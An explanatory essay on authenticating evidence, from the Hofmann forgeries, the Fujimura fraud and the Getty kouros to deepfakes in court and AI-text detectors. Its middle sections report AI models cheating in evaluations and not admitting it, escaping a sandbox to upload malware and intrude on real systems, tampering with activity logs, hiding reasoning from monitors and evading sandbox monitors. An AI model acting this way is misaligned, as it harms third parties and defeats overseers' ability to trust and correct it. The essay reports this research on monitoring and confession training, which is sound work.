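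According to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, scholars accepted the sheet because the handwriting matched confirmed samples of Smith's and the characters fitted Anthon's description. Anthon's description was in print, so a forger could follow it. The church historian Arrington described in his diary the meeting where the church's leaders first saw the sheet. The church's president called the discovery marvellous, and further study of its authenticity was to come later.

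Hofmann chose documents that had probably once existed, much as van Meegeren painted the religious Vermeers that scholars hoped to find. He stole old paper from archives and made his own ink. In 1984 he revealed the "Salamander letter", which gave an embarrassing account of how Smith found the gold plates behind the Book of Mormon, with a white salamander in place of an angel. Kenneth Rendell, a prominent dealer, found the ink, paper and postmark consistent with the period and saw no indication of forgery. After Hofmann was exposed, Rendell added that there had been no evidence the letter was genuine either.

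Hofmann also forged early Americana. In 1985 he offered a copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", a sheet from 1639 that was the first document printed in what is now the United States. No original survives. To give his copy a history, he planted another sheet with the same title in a New York bookshop and bought it to get a receipt.

By then he had also promised to sell the McLellin Collection, supposedly the papers of an early Mormon apostle, which he did not have. Steven Christensen, a collector, was helping to arrange the sale. On 15 October 1985 a bomb killed Christensen outside his office, and another killed Kathleen Sheets, whose husband had been Christensen's business partner. According to UEN's encyclopedia entry *Hofmann, Mark*, Hofmann planted the second bomb to make the bombings look connected to the partners' failing investment company. But a church leader took Christensen's place in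 the sale and rescheduled it for the next day. Hofmann made a third bomb, which went off in his own car and injured him.

### Cracked ink

The explosion made Hofmann a suspect, and investigators needed to know whether he had a motive. Two forensic document examiners, George Throckmorton and William Flynn, studied documents from the church's collection under a microscope. The ink on some of them had cracked like alligator skin. They sorted the documents by whether the ink was cracked, then asked church officials where each one had come from. Every document with cracked ink had come from Hofmann, directly or through someone else.

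If a quarter of the documents had come from the dealer, and ten had cracked ink for reasons unrelated to him, the chance that all ten were his would be about one in a million (0.25¹⁰). That makes coincidence implausible, but he might have innocently treated everything he sold with a preservative that cracked the ink. So the examiners made ink from old recipes and found that it cracked in the same way when they aged it chemically.

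Among Hofmann's possessions, police found a book on famous forgeries that contained a recipe for iron gall ink. In an interview with Gospel Tangents, a podcast on Mormon history, Throckmorton recalls that in November 1986 he found several of the ingredients in a toy chemistry set, and says that Hofmann's ink had fooled the FBI's laboratory. According to FAIR, a group that defends the church, he also warns against reducing document examination to a test for cracked ink.

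In January 1987 Hofmann, who had been charged with first-degree murder, pleaded guilty to two second-degree murders, theft and fraud. As part of the plea agreement, he answered prosecutors' questions about the forgeries in a series of prison interviews.

### What would have come out without the bombs

In *Forged LDS Documents and Cracked Ink*, Tanner and Tanner write that they began investigating the documents about a year and a half before the bombings. Their doubts deserved extra weight because they were well-known critics of the church and the Salamander letter suited their case. But they did not own the originals, and those who did were not persuaded.

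Hofmann would probably have got into trouble anyway, because he could not deliver the McLellin papers. That would have exposed him as a dealer who sold things he did not have, but people might still have trusted the documents he had already delivered.

The church could have done the sorting test in 1984, since it needed only a microscope and a list of who had supplied each document. But examiners had mostly looked at documents one at a time, and each looked genuine by itself. Without the murders, some of the forgeries would probably have come to light eventually, but many might still be in collections. In 1997, years after Hofmann confessed, Sotheby's auctioned a poem supposedly by Emily Dickinson that turned out to be one of his forgeries.

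### The tools that Fujimura buried

Shinichi Fujimura was a self-taught archaeologist who worked for a manufacturing company and looked for stone tools during his holidays. In 1981 he found some in a layer about 40,000 years old, which made them the oldest then known in Japan. Over the next two decades he made older and older finds, eventually going back more than half a million years, and colleagues said he had "God's hands".

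His tools passed inspection because most were old. He took them from his own collection, much of it only a few thousand years old, and pushed them into deeper layers. Archaeologists dated the finds by the volcanic ash around them, so a tool's apparent age depended on where it lay in the ground, and excavation destroyed the evidence of how it got there. A few specialists, including Shizuo Oda and Charles Keally in 1986, argued that the tools looked wrong for their supposed age, but most of the profession accepted them.

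In October 2000, reporters from the *Mainichi Shimbun* newspaper hid a camera at one of the archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura's sites and filmed him digging holes and burying tools. His team announced the finds the next day. The paper published the pictures on 5 November, and he confessed.

Fujimura at first admitted planting tools at two sites, then the next year admitted to 42. By 2003 the Japanese Archaeological Association had re-examined his work and rejected his finds at about 160 sites. Some of the tools had scratches and iron stains from farm machinery, which they could have picked up only near the surface. Good evidence of people in Japan now goes back about 38,000 years, less than a tenth of the age claimed for his oldest finds.

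His first confession therefore covered little more than 1% of the sites that investigators eventually rejected. The film showed only a few minutes at one site, but he could not shorten it or explain it away. It was valuable mainly because it gave archaeologists a reason to reexamine the rest of his work.

A forger's confession can cover years of work that nobody watched, but the forger decides what to include and may benefit from confessing. Van Meegeren confessed to defend himself against a charge of collaboration, and Hofmann confessed as part of a plea bargain. The most useful parts of a confession are those a checker can confirm independently, such as a recipe for ink that cracks when someone else makes it.

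### Training models to confess

Developers can train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI described such a method in December 2025:

1. The model answers a task as usual.
2. It then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts.
3. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the answer.

Like a plea agreement, this is meant to ensure that the model loses little by telling the truth. The third step is difficult because the grader must be able to determine what really happened. If the grader can recognise only some kinds of shortcut, training rewards the model for admitting those and may teach it little about admitting the rest. A model also can't report an error it hasn't detected.

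Measurements of how often a model reports its own misconduct are easy to misread. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 runs out of 100 and fails to report 4 of them. Unreported misconduct then occurs in only 4% of all runs, but the model has failed to report 40% of its misconduct. Someone deciding whether to believe a report of no misconduct needs to know both figures.

Later tests of ordinary questioning are discouraging. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a real misunderstanding.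 Because these results come from ordinary questioning, they do not show how well a model trained to confess would do.

An admission is still useful evidence. If a model admits to cheating in 45% of the runs where it cheats and falsely admits to it in 1% of honest runs, an admission is 45 times as likely after cheating as after an honest run. A denial is only 1.8 times as likely after an honest run as after cheating (99% against 55%).

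### Visible reasoning as a record of the making

Visible reasoning is the closest AI equivalent to the film of Fujimura. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so for hard problems it often has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. When the answer depends on those steps, the text shows part of how the model got there. But the text is also partly testimony, because the model writes it.

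In the cheating tests, AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before those that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway. Such reasoning is strong evidence against a model, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

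A more serious case began as another cybersecurity exercise. According to its instructions, Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

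Anthropic first reported, in July 2026, that the model seemed to have believed it. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

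That gap doesn't prove the model was lying. Unlike the model, the copies had not spent hours on a task that would have to stop if the internet was real, and people also read evidence differently once they are committed to something. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased and found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Readings of the model's internal activity hinted at unstated doubts, but Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive.

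The bias also affected a newer AI monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Asking in the middle of the work

Researchers can cut a model's transcript at any point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Nobody could have stopped Hofmann halfway through forging a letter, questioned him, and then let him carry on as if nothing had happened.

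When Anthropic did this with the PyPI transcript, the answers depended heavily on timing. Soon after the model had decided to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. By action 250, only about 15% did. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the share of answers admitting possible harm from 13% to 27%.

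Researchers also asked the model why it was continuing if there was some chance of harm. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said it was certain the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7% of cases.

The wording of a question can also push a model towards confessing. In a different incident, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into other companies' systems after persuading itself that it was inside a replica of the internet. When researchers asked the model whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer. But in the published example, they had already told the model in the question which evidence it had explained away. Models often agree with the person questioning them, so an admission after a leading question is weaker evidence than one the model volunteers. Better evidence of bias came from another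 copy of the model, which judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

A model may also act differently from how it says it would. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the same unreleased model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it went on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar in simulated versions of an incident from AISI's own testing. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

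### Models that leave less to watch

Visible reasoning is useful mainly because models have needed it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that this need is weakening, along with several related properties. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of these are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

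OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well on them that the estimate is rough. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

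A model that can do this much silently could also work out how to cheat without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. But planning a deception is different from solving a mathematics problem, and these tests did not measure whether models can do it silently.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described poor control as a reassuring limitation. The models AISI tested were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

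In a third experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

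Watching makers can also change how they behave. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. The *Mainichi* reporters had to hide their camera for a similar reason. Hiding a monitor from a model is harder because models learn from published text, including descriptions of how developers monitor them. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

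OpenAI has acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models to its new Astra model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for causes at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models could do more without visible reasoning if they were better at predicting text or had certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

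Checkers can still catch misconduct by reading a model's visible reasoning. For example, Astra agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, and their reasoning openly showed it. AISI considers monitoring most useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model could not have done the task without it. A developer can test this by giving the model the same task with written reasoning turned off.

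### Running the maker again

Testers can repeat a whole task many times. A developer that has kept the model and its transcript can also restart the task hundreds of times from the same point partway through, with or without a change, and measure how the results vary.

A single run can be badly misleading. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A tester who ran it once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, a tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

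Good behaviour can be just as unrepresentative. The unreleased model that broke into other companies' systems eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it has an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if its decisions tend to repeat one another, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is true, and longer reruns would help settle it.

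Reruns can also test what caused an action. Anthropic changed the PyPI transcript in several ways before restarting Mythos 5:

| Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
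| Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

The first row is the most useful for judging visible reasoning. If the model had been acting on its stated belief that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. The change affected what the model wrote but hardly affected what it did. The last two rows suggest that the model was partly just continuing what it had already been doing.

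A rerun shows what a model tends to do, but not what it was "thinking" the first time. It also cannot fully restore the original situation. In the longer reruns, another AI model had to invent the outside computers' responses, and a mistake in those could reveal to the model that the situation was simulated. The restarted model also inherits the transcript up to that point, including its own earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Anthropic mostly used AI graders to classify the results, and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

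Starting from the beginning avoids the inherited misconduct, but the model may recognize that the environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident for its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated.

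## Deciding when the checks disagree

A checker may trace an item's history, study its appearance, test its materials, consult other examiners and still get conflicting answers. This happened to the J. Paul Getty Museum in California with a marble statue that it studied for decades. A checker in that position has to act while still in doubt, and the right action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

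### The Getty kouros

A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing naked youth, and only about a dozen survive complete. On 18 September 1983, another, larger than life, arrived at the Getty in seven pieces. According to its papers, Jean Lauffenburger, a collector in Geneva, had owned it since the 1930s. The museum bought it in 1985, reportedly for about $10 million.

The fullest account of the evidence is in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (J. Paul Getty Museum and Museum of Cycladic Art, 1993), which collects papers from a meeting in Athens the year before. The main argument for the statue's age was geological. The marble, probably from the island of Thasos, is mostly dolomite, a mineral containing calcium and magnesium. The geologist Stanley Margolis reported that a thin surface layer had lost its magnesium and turned into calcite. He thought this took centuries and that no forger could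 speed it up. Marion True, the Getty's curator of antiquities, recalls that she and her colleagues seemed at last to have an objective test.

Many archaeologists disliked the statue's style. Its hair resembled that of kouroi from around 600 BC, its hands those of a statue from a few decades later, and its feet those of statues from after 550 BC. It looked like work from Athens and nearby regions, but sculptors there were not known to have used Thasian marble so early. The sculptor had also worked around a flaw in the forehead, although other sculptors of the period abandoned pieces when flaws appeared. Evelyn Harrison, who had spent years studying fragments of such statues, wrote that when she first saw it "somehow it looked new".

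The papers turned out to be forged. One was a photocopy of a letter dated 1952, supposedly from Ernst Langlotz, a great authority on Greek sculpture. The postal code in its letterhead did not exist until 1972. Another letter, dated 1955, mentioned a bank account opened in 1963. When the museum asked for the originals, it was told they had disappeared.

The forged letters removed any reason to believe the account of where the statue had been. They did not prove the statue was a fake, because dealers also invent histories for looted antiquities.

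### The geological argument fails

In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found a small kouros torso in Basel that was certainly fake. Like the Getty's kouros, it had sloping shoulders and was made of Thasian dolomite. The Getty bought the torso for study and re-examined its own statue. True told the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy* that this time the staff wanted to find the flaw that proved the statue a fake, but could not.

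The torso had marks from power tools and a surface produced by a simple acid bath. The kouros had neither, and its marble came from a different block. But the new tests also undermined the original argument for the statue's age. The statue's surface layer was mostly calcium oxalate, which forms when oxalic acid reacts with the stone. Lichens produce oxalic acid, and forgers use it to clean marble. Around the same time, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*, researchers showed that magnesium could be removed from dolomitic marble artificially.

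Radiocarbon dating of the layer gave an age of several thousand years, but the scientists could not know where all the carbon came from. Layers they had just made with acid baths gave similar ages. The date was therefore about as likely for a new layer as for an old one, a likelihood ratio of about one.

Jerry Podany, the museum's conservator, and his colleagues also tried more than 200 times to reproduce the surface. A few samples looked similar to the naked eye, but none matched under high magnification. These failures are evidence against a forger having used an ordinary recipe. They are weaker evidence against a patient forger hoping to make millions of dollars, because the team dropped recipes that were too exotic, expensive or slow.

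### Nineteen specialists in Athens

The nineteen specialists at the 1992 meeting did not reach a consensus. Some drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Ilse Kleemann thought the position of the feet was among the strongest evidence that the kouros was genuine, while Ismini Trianti thought a forger had virtually copied the feet from a known statue. Two sculptors studied the tool marks. Peter Rockwell found techniques that modern carvers no longer use, but Stelios Triantis concluded that the marks did not match how sculptors worked in the sixth century BC.

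Brunilde Ridgway, who defended the statue, objected that critics were arguing both ways. If a detail had a parallel in a genuine kouros, they said the forger had copied it, and if it had none, they said the forger had not known any better. Someone who argues like this will count every detail against the statue.

John Boardman of Oxford tried a better method. He went through photographs of accepted kouroi and asked himself how he would react if each one came onto the market without documents. Several failed. He knew they were genuine, so the test wasn't blind, but it suggested that judging by style would reject a fair number of real statues. Ridgway pointed out that scholars had at first thought the Anavyssos kouros was a fake. It is now one of the best-known kouroi and a standard of comparison for the Getty's.

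The museum displayed the statue for years with the label "Greek, about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". In April 2018 it reopened its renovated galleries without the kouros. "It's fake, so it's not helpful to show it along with authentic material," the director, Timothy Potts, says in The New York Times' *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa* (2018). Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018), an archaeology blog post, quotes a newspaper report that the museum had not formally reclassified the statue as a forgery and that the label still stood. Potts was more cautious by then, a few days later, and said only that opinion among art historians now leaned against the statue's authenticity. The museum therefore seems to treat the kouros as a probable fake without claiming proof. The statue is in storage, and people can see it by appointment.

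### Why Yale could settle the Vinland Map

The Vinland Map supposedly showed that Europeans had mapped part of North America decades before Columbus sailed. Yale University published it in 1965 as a fifteenth-century work. In the early 1970s the chemist Walter McCrone found that the ink contained anatase, a form of titanium dioxide that manufacturers began selling as a pigment only in the twentieth century. In the 1980s a team at the University of California, Davis, found only traces of titanium and questioned his conclusion that the ink was modern. Radiocarbon dating later placed the parchment in the fifteenth century, but a forger could have used old parchment.

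McCrone analysed tiny particles of ink, while the Davis team measured small areas of the map, including the parchment under the ink, so each side could say that the other's measurements were unrepresentative. In 2021 Yale's conservators and scientists scanned the whole map with X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements without damaging the object. They found titanium throughout the lines and writing, and little of the iron they would expect in medieval ink. They also found that someone had written over a bookbinder's Latin note on the back, apparently to make the map seem to belong with a genuine manuscript. Yale announced that the map was a fake.

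The two cases differ mostly in their materials. Someone made the map's ink, and its ingredients could show when. The kouros's marble is millions of years old no matter who carved it, so the scientists had to date the surface, and they did not know how fast such a surface forms or what a forger could do to it. Norbert Baer, a conservation scientist at the Athens meeting, said stone was the hardest material to prove authentic. More laboratory work may therefore settle one dispute and leave another unresolved. Boardman said that a photograph of someone making the statue would persuade him.

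### A rule for accepting and rejecting

A checker can choose sensibly without knowing for certain whether an item is genuine. Let p be the chance that the item is false, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting costs p × A on average, and rejecting costs (1 − p) × R. Accepting is cheaper only if:

p < R / (A + R)

Suppose wrongly accepting an item does 99 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. The limit is then 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. In the worked example at the start, about 1.2% of the items that passed a good test were false, which is over the limit. Accepting such an item would do 0.012 × 99, or about 1.19, units of harm on average, and rejecting it would do 0.988 × 1, or about 0.99.

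| Cost of a wrong acceptance, compared with a wrong rejection | Accept only if the chance that the item is false is below |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

Checkers who agree about the evidence may still disagree about which mistake is worse. At the Athens meeting, Helmut Kyrieleis cited the archaeologist Adolf Furtwängler's view that calling an ancient work a fake is far worse than falling for a good imitation. True stressed the opposite danger, that an accepted fake can mislead generations of students.

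Invented numbers show how much this matters for the kouros. Suppose a checker starts with even odds and judges that:

- an ancient statue is eight times as likely as a forgery to have such a surface;
- a forgery is three times as likely to come with forged papers;
- a forgery is twice as likely to mix styles in this way.

The odds that the statue is genuine are then 8 to 6, so the chance of forgery is about 43%. If the surface favours an ancient statue by only two to one, the chance of forgery is 75%. A museum that used the 1% limit would refuse the statue in both cases. Someone who thought a wrong rejection nine times as bad as a wrong acceptance would set the limit at 90% and accept it in both, so neither would need to settle the argument about the surface before deciding.

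The person deciding may not be the one harmed by a mistake. If a company sells an AI system for reading scans, a wrong rejection loses the company a sale, while a wrong acceptance may harm a patient's health. The formula should count everyone's losses, so the company is a poor choice to set the limit alone.

### Testing again, limiting the use or waiting

Rejecting an item with a 1.2% chance of being false means throwing away a great many good ones. Often it is better to pay for another test. Suppose a second test also passes 95% of genuine items and 10% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. For 10,000 items that have passed the first test:

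1. About 120 are false and 9,880 genuine.
2. The second test passes 12 of the false ones and 9,386 of the genuine ones, so about 0.13% of the items that pass are false. These are safe to accept.
3. The checker wrongly accepts 12 items, at a cost of 1,188 units, and wrongly rejects 494, at a cost of 494.

The total is 1,682 units, or about 0.17 per item, compared with 0.99 for rejecting everything. The second test is therefore worth buying at any price below about 0.82 units per item. But if the forgeries that passed the first test pass the second as often as genuine items do, the second test is worth nothing. A checker should order another test only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

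Accepting an item for limited use reduces the harm a mistake can do. The Getty displayed the kouros but used its label to warn scholars not to base theories on it. A company could run an AI-written payroll program alongside its old one for a month without using it to pay anyone. If that reduced the harm of a wrong acceptance from 99 units to 9, the limit on the chance of error would rise to 10%, and a program with a 1.2% chance of being wrong would pass. But people may forget the restriction, for example by citing a provisional result in a later paper as an established fact.

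Waiting makes sense when delay does little harm and better evidence is likely to arrive. Yale could keep the map in its library until scanning methods improved. Before buying the statue in 1985, the Getty could likewise have waited for someone to produce the original letters. But a doctor with a disputed scan may have only hours to decide, and a prisoner waiting on a disputed recording stays in prison during the delay, much as if the recording had been rejected.

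### How American courts decide

Courts divide the decision into stages. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item must give enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For a photograph, a witness's testimony that it fairly shows the scene is usually enough. The judge can admit the photograph without believing the witness. The jury then decides whether the photograph is genuine and how much weight to give it.

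This first stage is a form of acceptance for limited use. The standard can be low because the other side can still question the witness, offer its own evidence and argue that the item is fake. Judges can also exclude an item if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

The final decision must meet a higher standard. In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, which corresponds to treating both errors in the table as equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to express this as a number. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, the formula gives about 91% as the minimum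 probability of guilt needed to convict.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that purported to show a real witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat, the face showed little emotion and the expressions repeated. She concluded that the video was an AI-generated deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025 as a penalty. The plaintiffs objected that she had suspected AI but not proved it, and in November she refused to reconsider.

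Tan and colleagues describe the case as one of the earliest documented examples of a deepfake in court. It shows that an attentive judge can catch a clumsy deepfake under existing law, but it is weak evidence about whether judges catch good ones, which may have passed unnoticed.

### The proposed federal rules

The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has considered two changes. The first, proposed Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone knows a machine produced, such as a program's estimate of how a crash happened. If a party offers such output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the same tests as for expert testimony. The output would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

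An expert who estimates a car's speed has to satisfy these tests, but a party might avoid them by offering a program's estimate without an expert. The proposal is meant to prevent that. Critics reply that courts can already require an expert, and that the rule might encourage parties to do without one. The Justice Department voted against publishing the proposal.

The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. As of late 2026, the rule is not in force. Even if every later body approved it, under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

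Rule 707 would not have applied to the *Mendones* video, which the plaintiffs offered as an ordinary recording. The committee drafted a separate rule for suspected deepfakes, an addition to Rule 901, but held it in reserve instead of publishing it with Rule 707. It has two steps:

1. The party that objects must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that AI fabricated the item. An accusation alone is not enough.
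2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

### For and against special rules for deepfakes

Supporters of a special rule argue that the present bar is too low to keep out convincing fakes. For example, existing rules let someone who knows a person's voice identify it on a recording, but a cloned voice may fool even a close relative, who would then give honest but mistaken testimony. Cross-examination is less likely to expose the mistake, because it works best on witnesses who are lying or unsure. Jurors may also remember a vivid video even after hearing reasons to doubt it.

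The case against special rules is partly historical. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) argues that courts have long dealt with evidence that is easy to falsify, including spoken testimony, paintings and photographs. Courts can hear a witness without a lie detector because the other side can ask who the witness is, what they stand to gain and what else supports their story. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to learn to treat recordings the same way.

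They also point out that many reforms assume there will always be a way to tell a fake recording from a real one. They ask what would happen if fakes became free to make and perfect. Experts and detection software would be useless, but lawyers could still ask where a recording came from and whether other evidence fits it. Banning deepfakes would not solve the problem, partly because the First Amendment limits what speech American governments can prohibit.

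This argument is strongest for a full trial with capable lawyers on both sides, which many disputes don't have. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who allegedly sent sellers AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether AI had produced the pictures. Nobody cross-examines the customer in a refund dispute like this. Even in court, someone without a lawyer may not know how to challenge a recording or be able to pay an expert.

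The reserve draft seems a reasonable compromise if deepfakes become common in court. Its first step protects parties from baseless accusations, and its second puts the burden on whoever is most likely to have the original file and know its history. But it would do little against a perfect fake, because the objecting party might have no evidence to offer at the first step. It could also exclude genuine recordings that a victim or bystander cannot authenticate, such as a video that arrived anonymously.

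### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

If people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can call it a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Diamantis and colleagues recount that in August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. The same year, some people in Britain falsely claimed that Mark Matlock, a parliamentary candidate, was an AI creation.

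Tesla's lawyers made the same argument in court in 2023, when a family suing the company over a fatal crash wanted to use recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about its driver-assistance system. The lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic and said Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called this argument deeply troubling because any famous person could use it to avoid responsibility for what they had said. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

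Honest checkers also reject genuine evidence. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people called more than a third of the real photographs synthetic. Detection software makes the same mistake, and how often depends on how the checker uses it. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 genuine photographs. The next table shows the results by how many detectors had to agree. Its last column is calculated for a collection where one image in a hundred is AI-generated.

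| Detectors that must flag an image | AI images caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of flagged images that are really AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% | about 4% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% | about 30% |
| All three | 6.5% | none of 2,000 | cannot be estimated reliably |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed more than 90% of the false alarms, but let through about 30% of the fakes instead of 4%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. An insurer that is only choosing claims for a closer look might accept many false alarms, but a prosecutor should not. Even with two detectors, about 70% of the flagged images in this collection would be genuine. Ali compares the two-detector rule to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts.

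The genuine photographs in that test all dated from 2014 or earlier. Recent phones process pictures much more heavily, so the false-alarm rate on new photographs could be higher.

### People wrongly accused of using AI

Someone whose photograph is wrongly rejected can lose a refund, but a student whose essay is wrongly rejected can be accused of cheating. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, they labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely made this mistake on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors tended to flag predictable wording, which is common when people write in a second language with a smaller vocabulary. Detectors have changed since then, so the 61% is a poor guide to current products, but the study shows that an acceptable average error rate can hide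 a very high one for a particular group.

The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. A dismissal does not prove that a student worked without AI, but an investigation can harm even a student who is cleared. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her academic record showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

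The decision rule applies to accusations too. Suppose wrongly punishing a student is nine times as bad as letting a cheat go. Then a university should punish only when the chance of cheating is above 90%. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written against the rules, and that a detector catches 80 of them and flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, or 9. Of the 89 students it flags, 80 cheated, or 89.9%, so even this very good detector falls just short of the standard. If it flagged 5% of honest essays, 45 of the 125 students flagged would be innocent, and only 64% of the accusations would be right.

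A flag can still justify a closer look, as long as it has no consequences by itself. The teacher could ask to see earlier drafts or the document's editing history, or talk to the student about the essay for ten minutes. An honest student may have kept no drafts and may be nervous, so missing drafts or poor answers should not settle the matter either.
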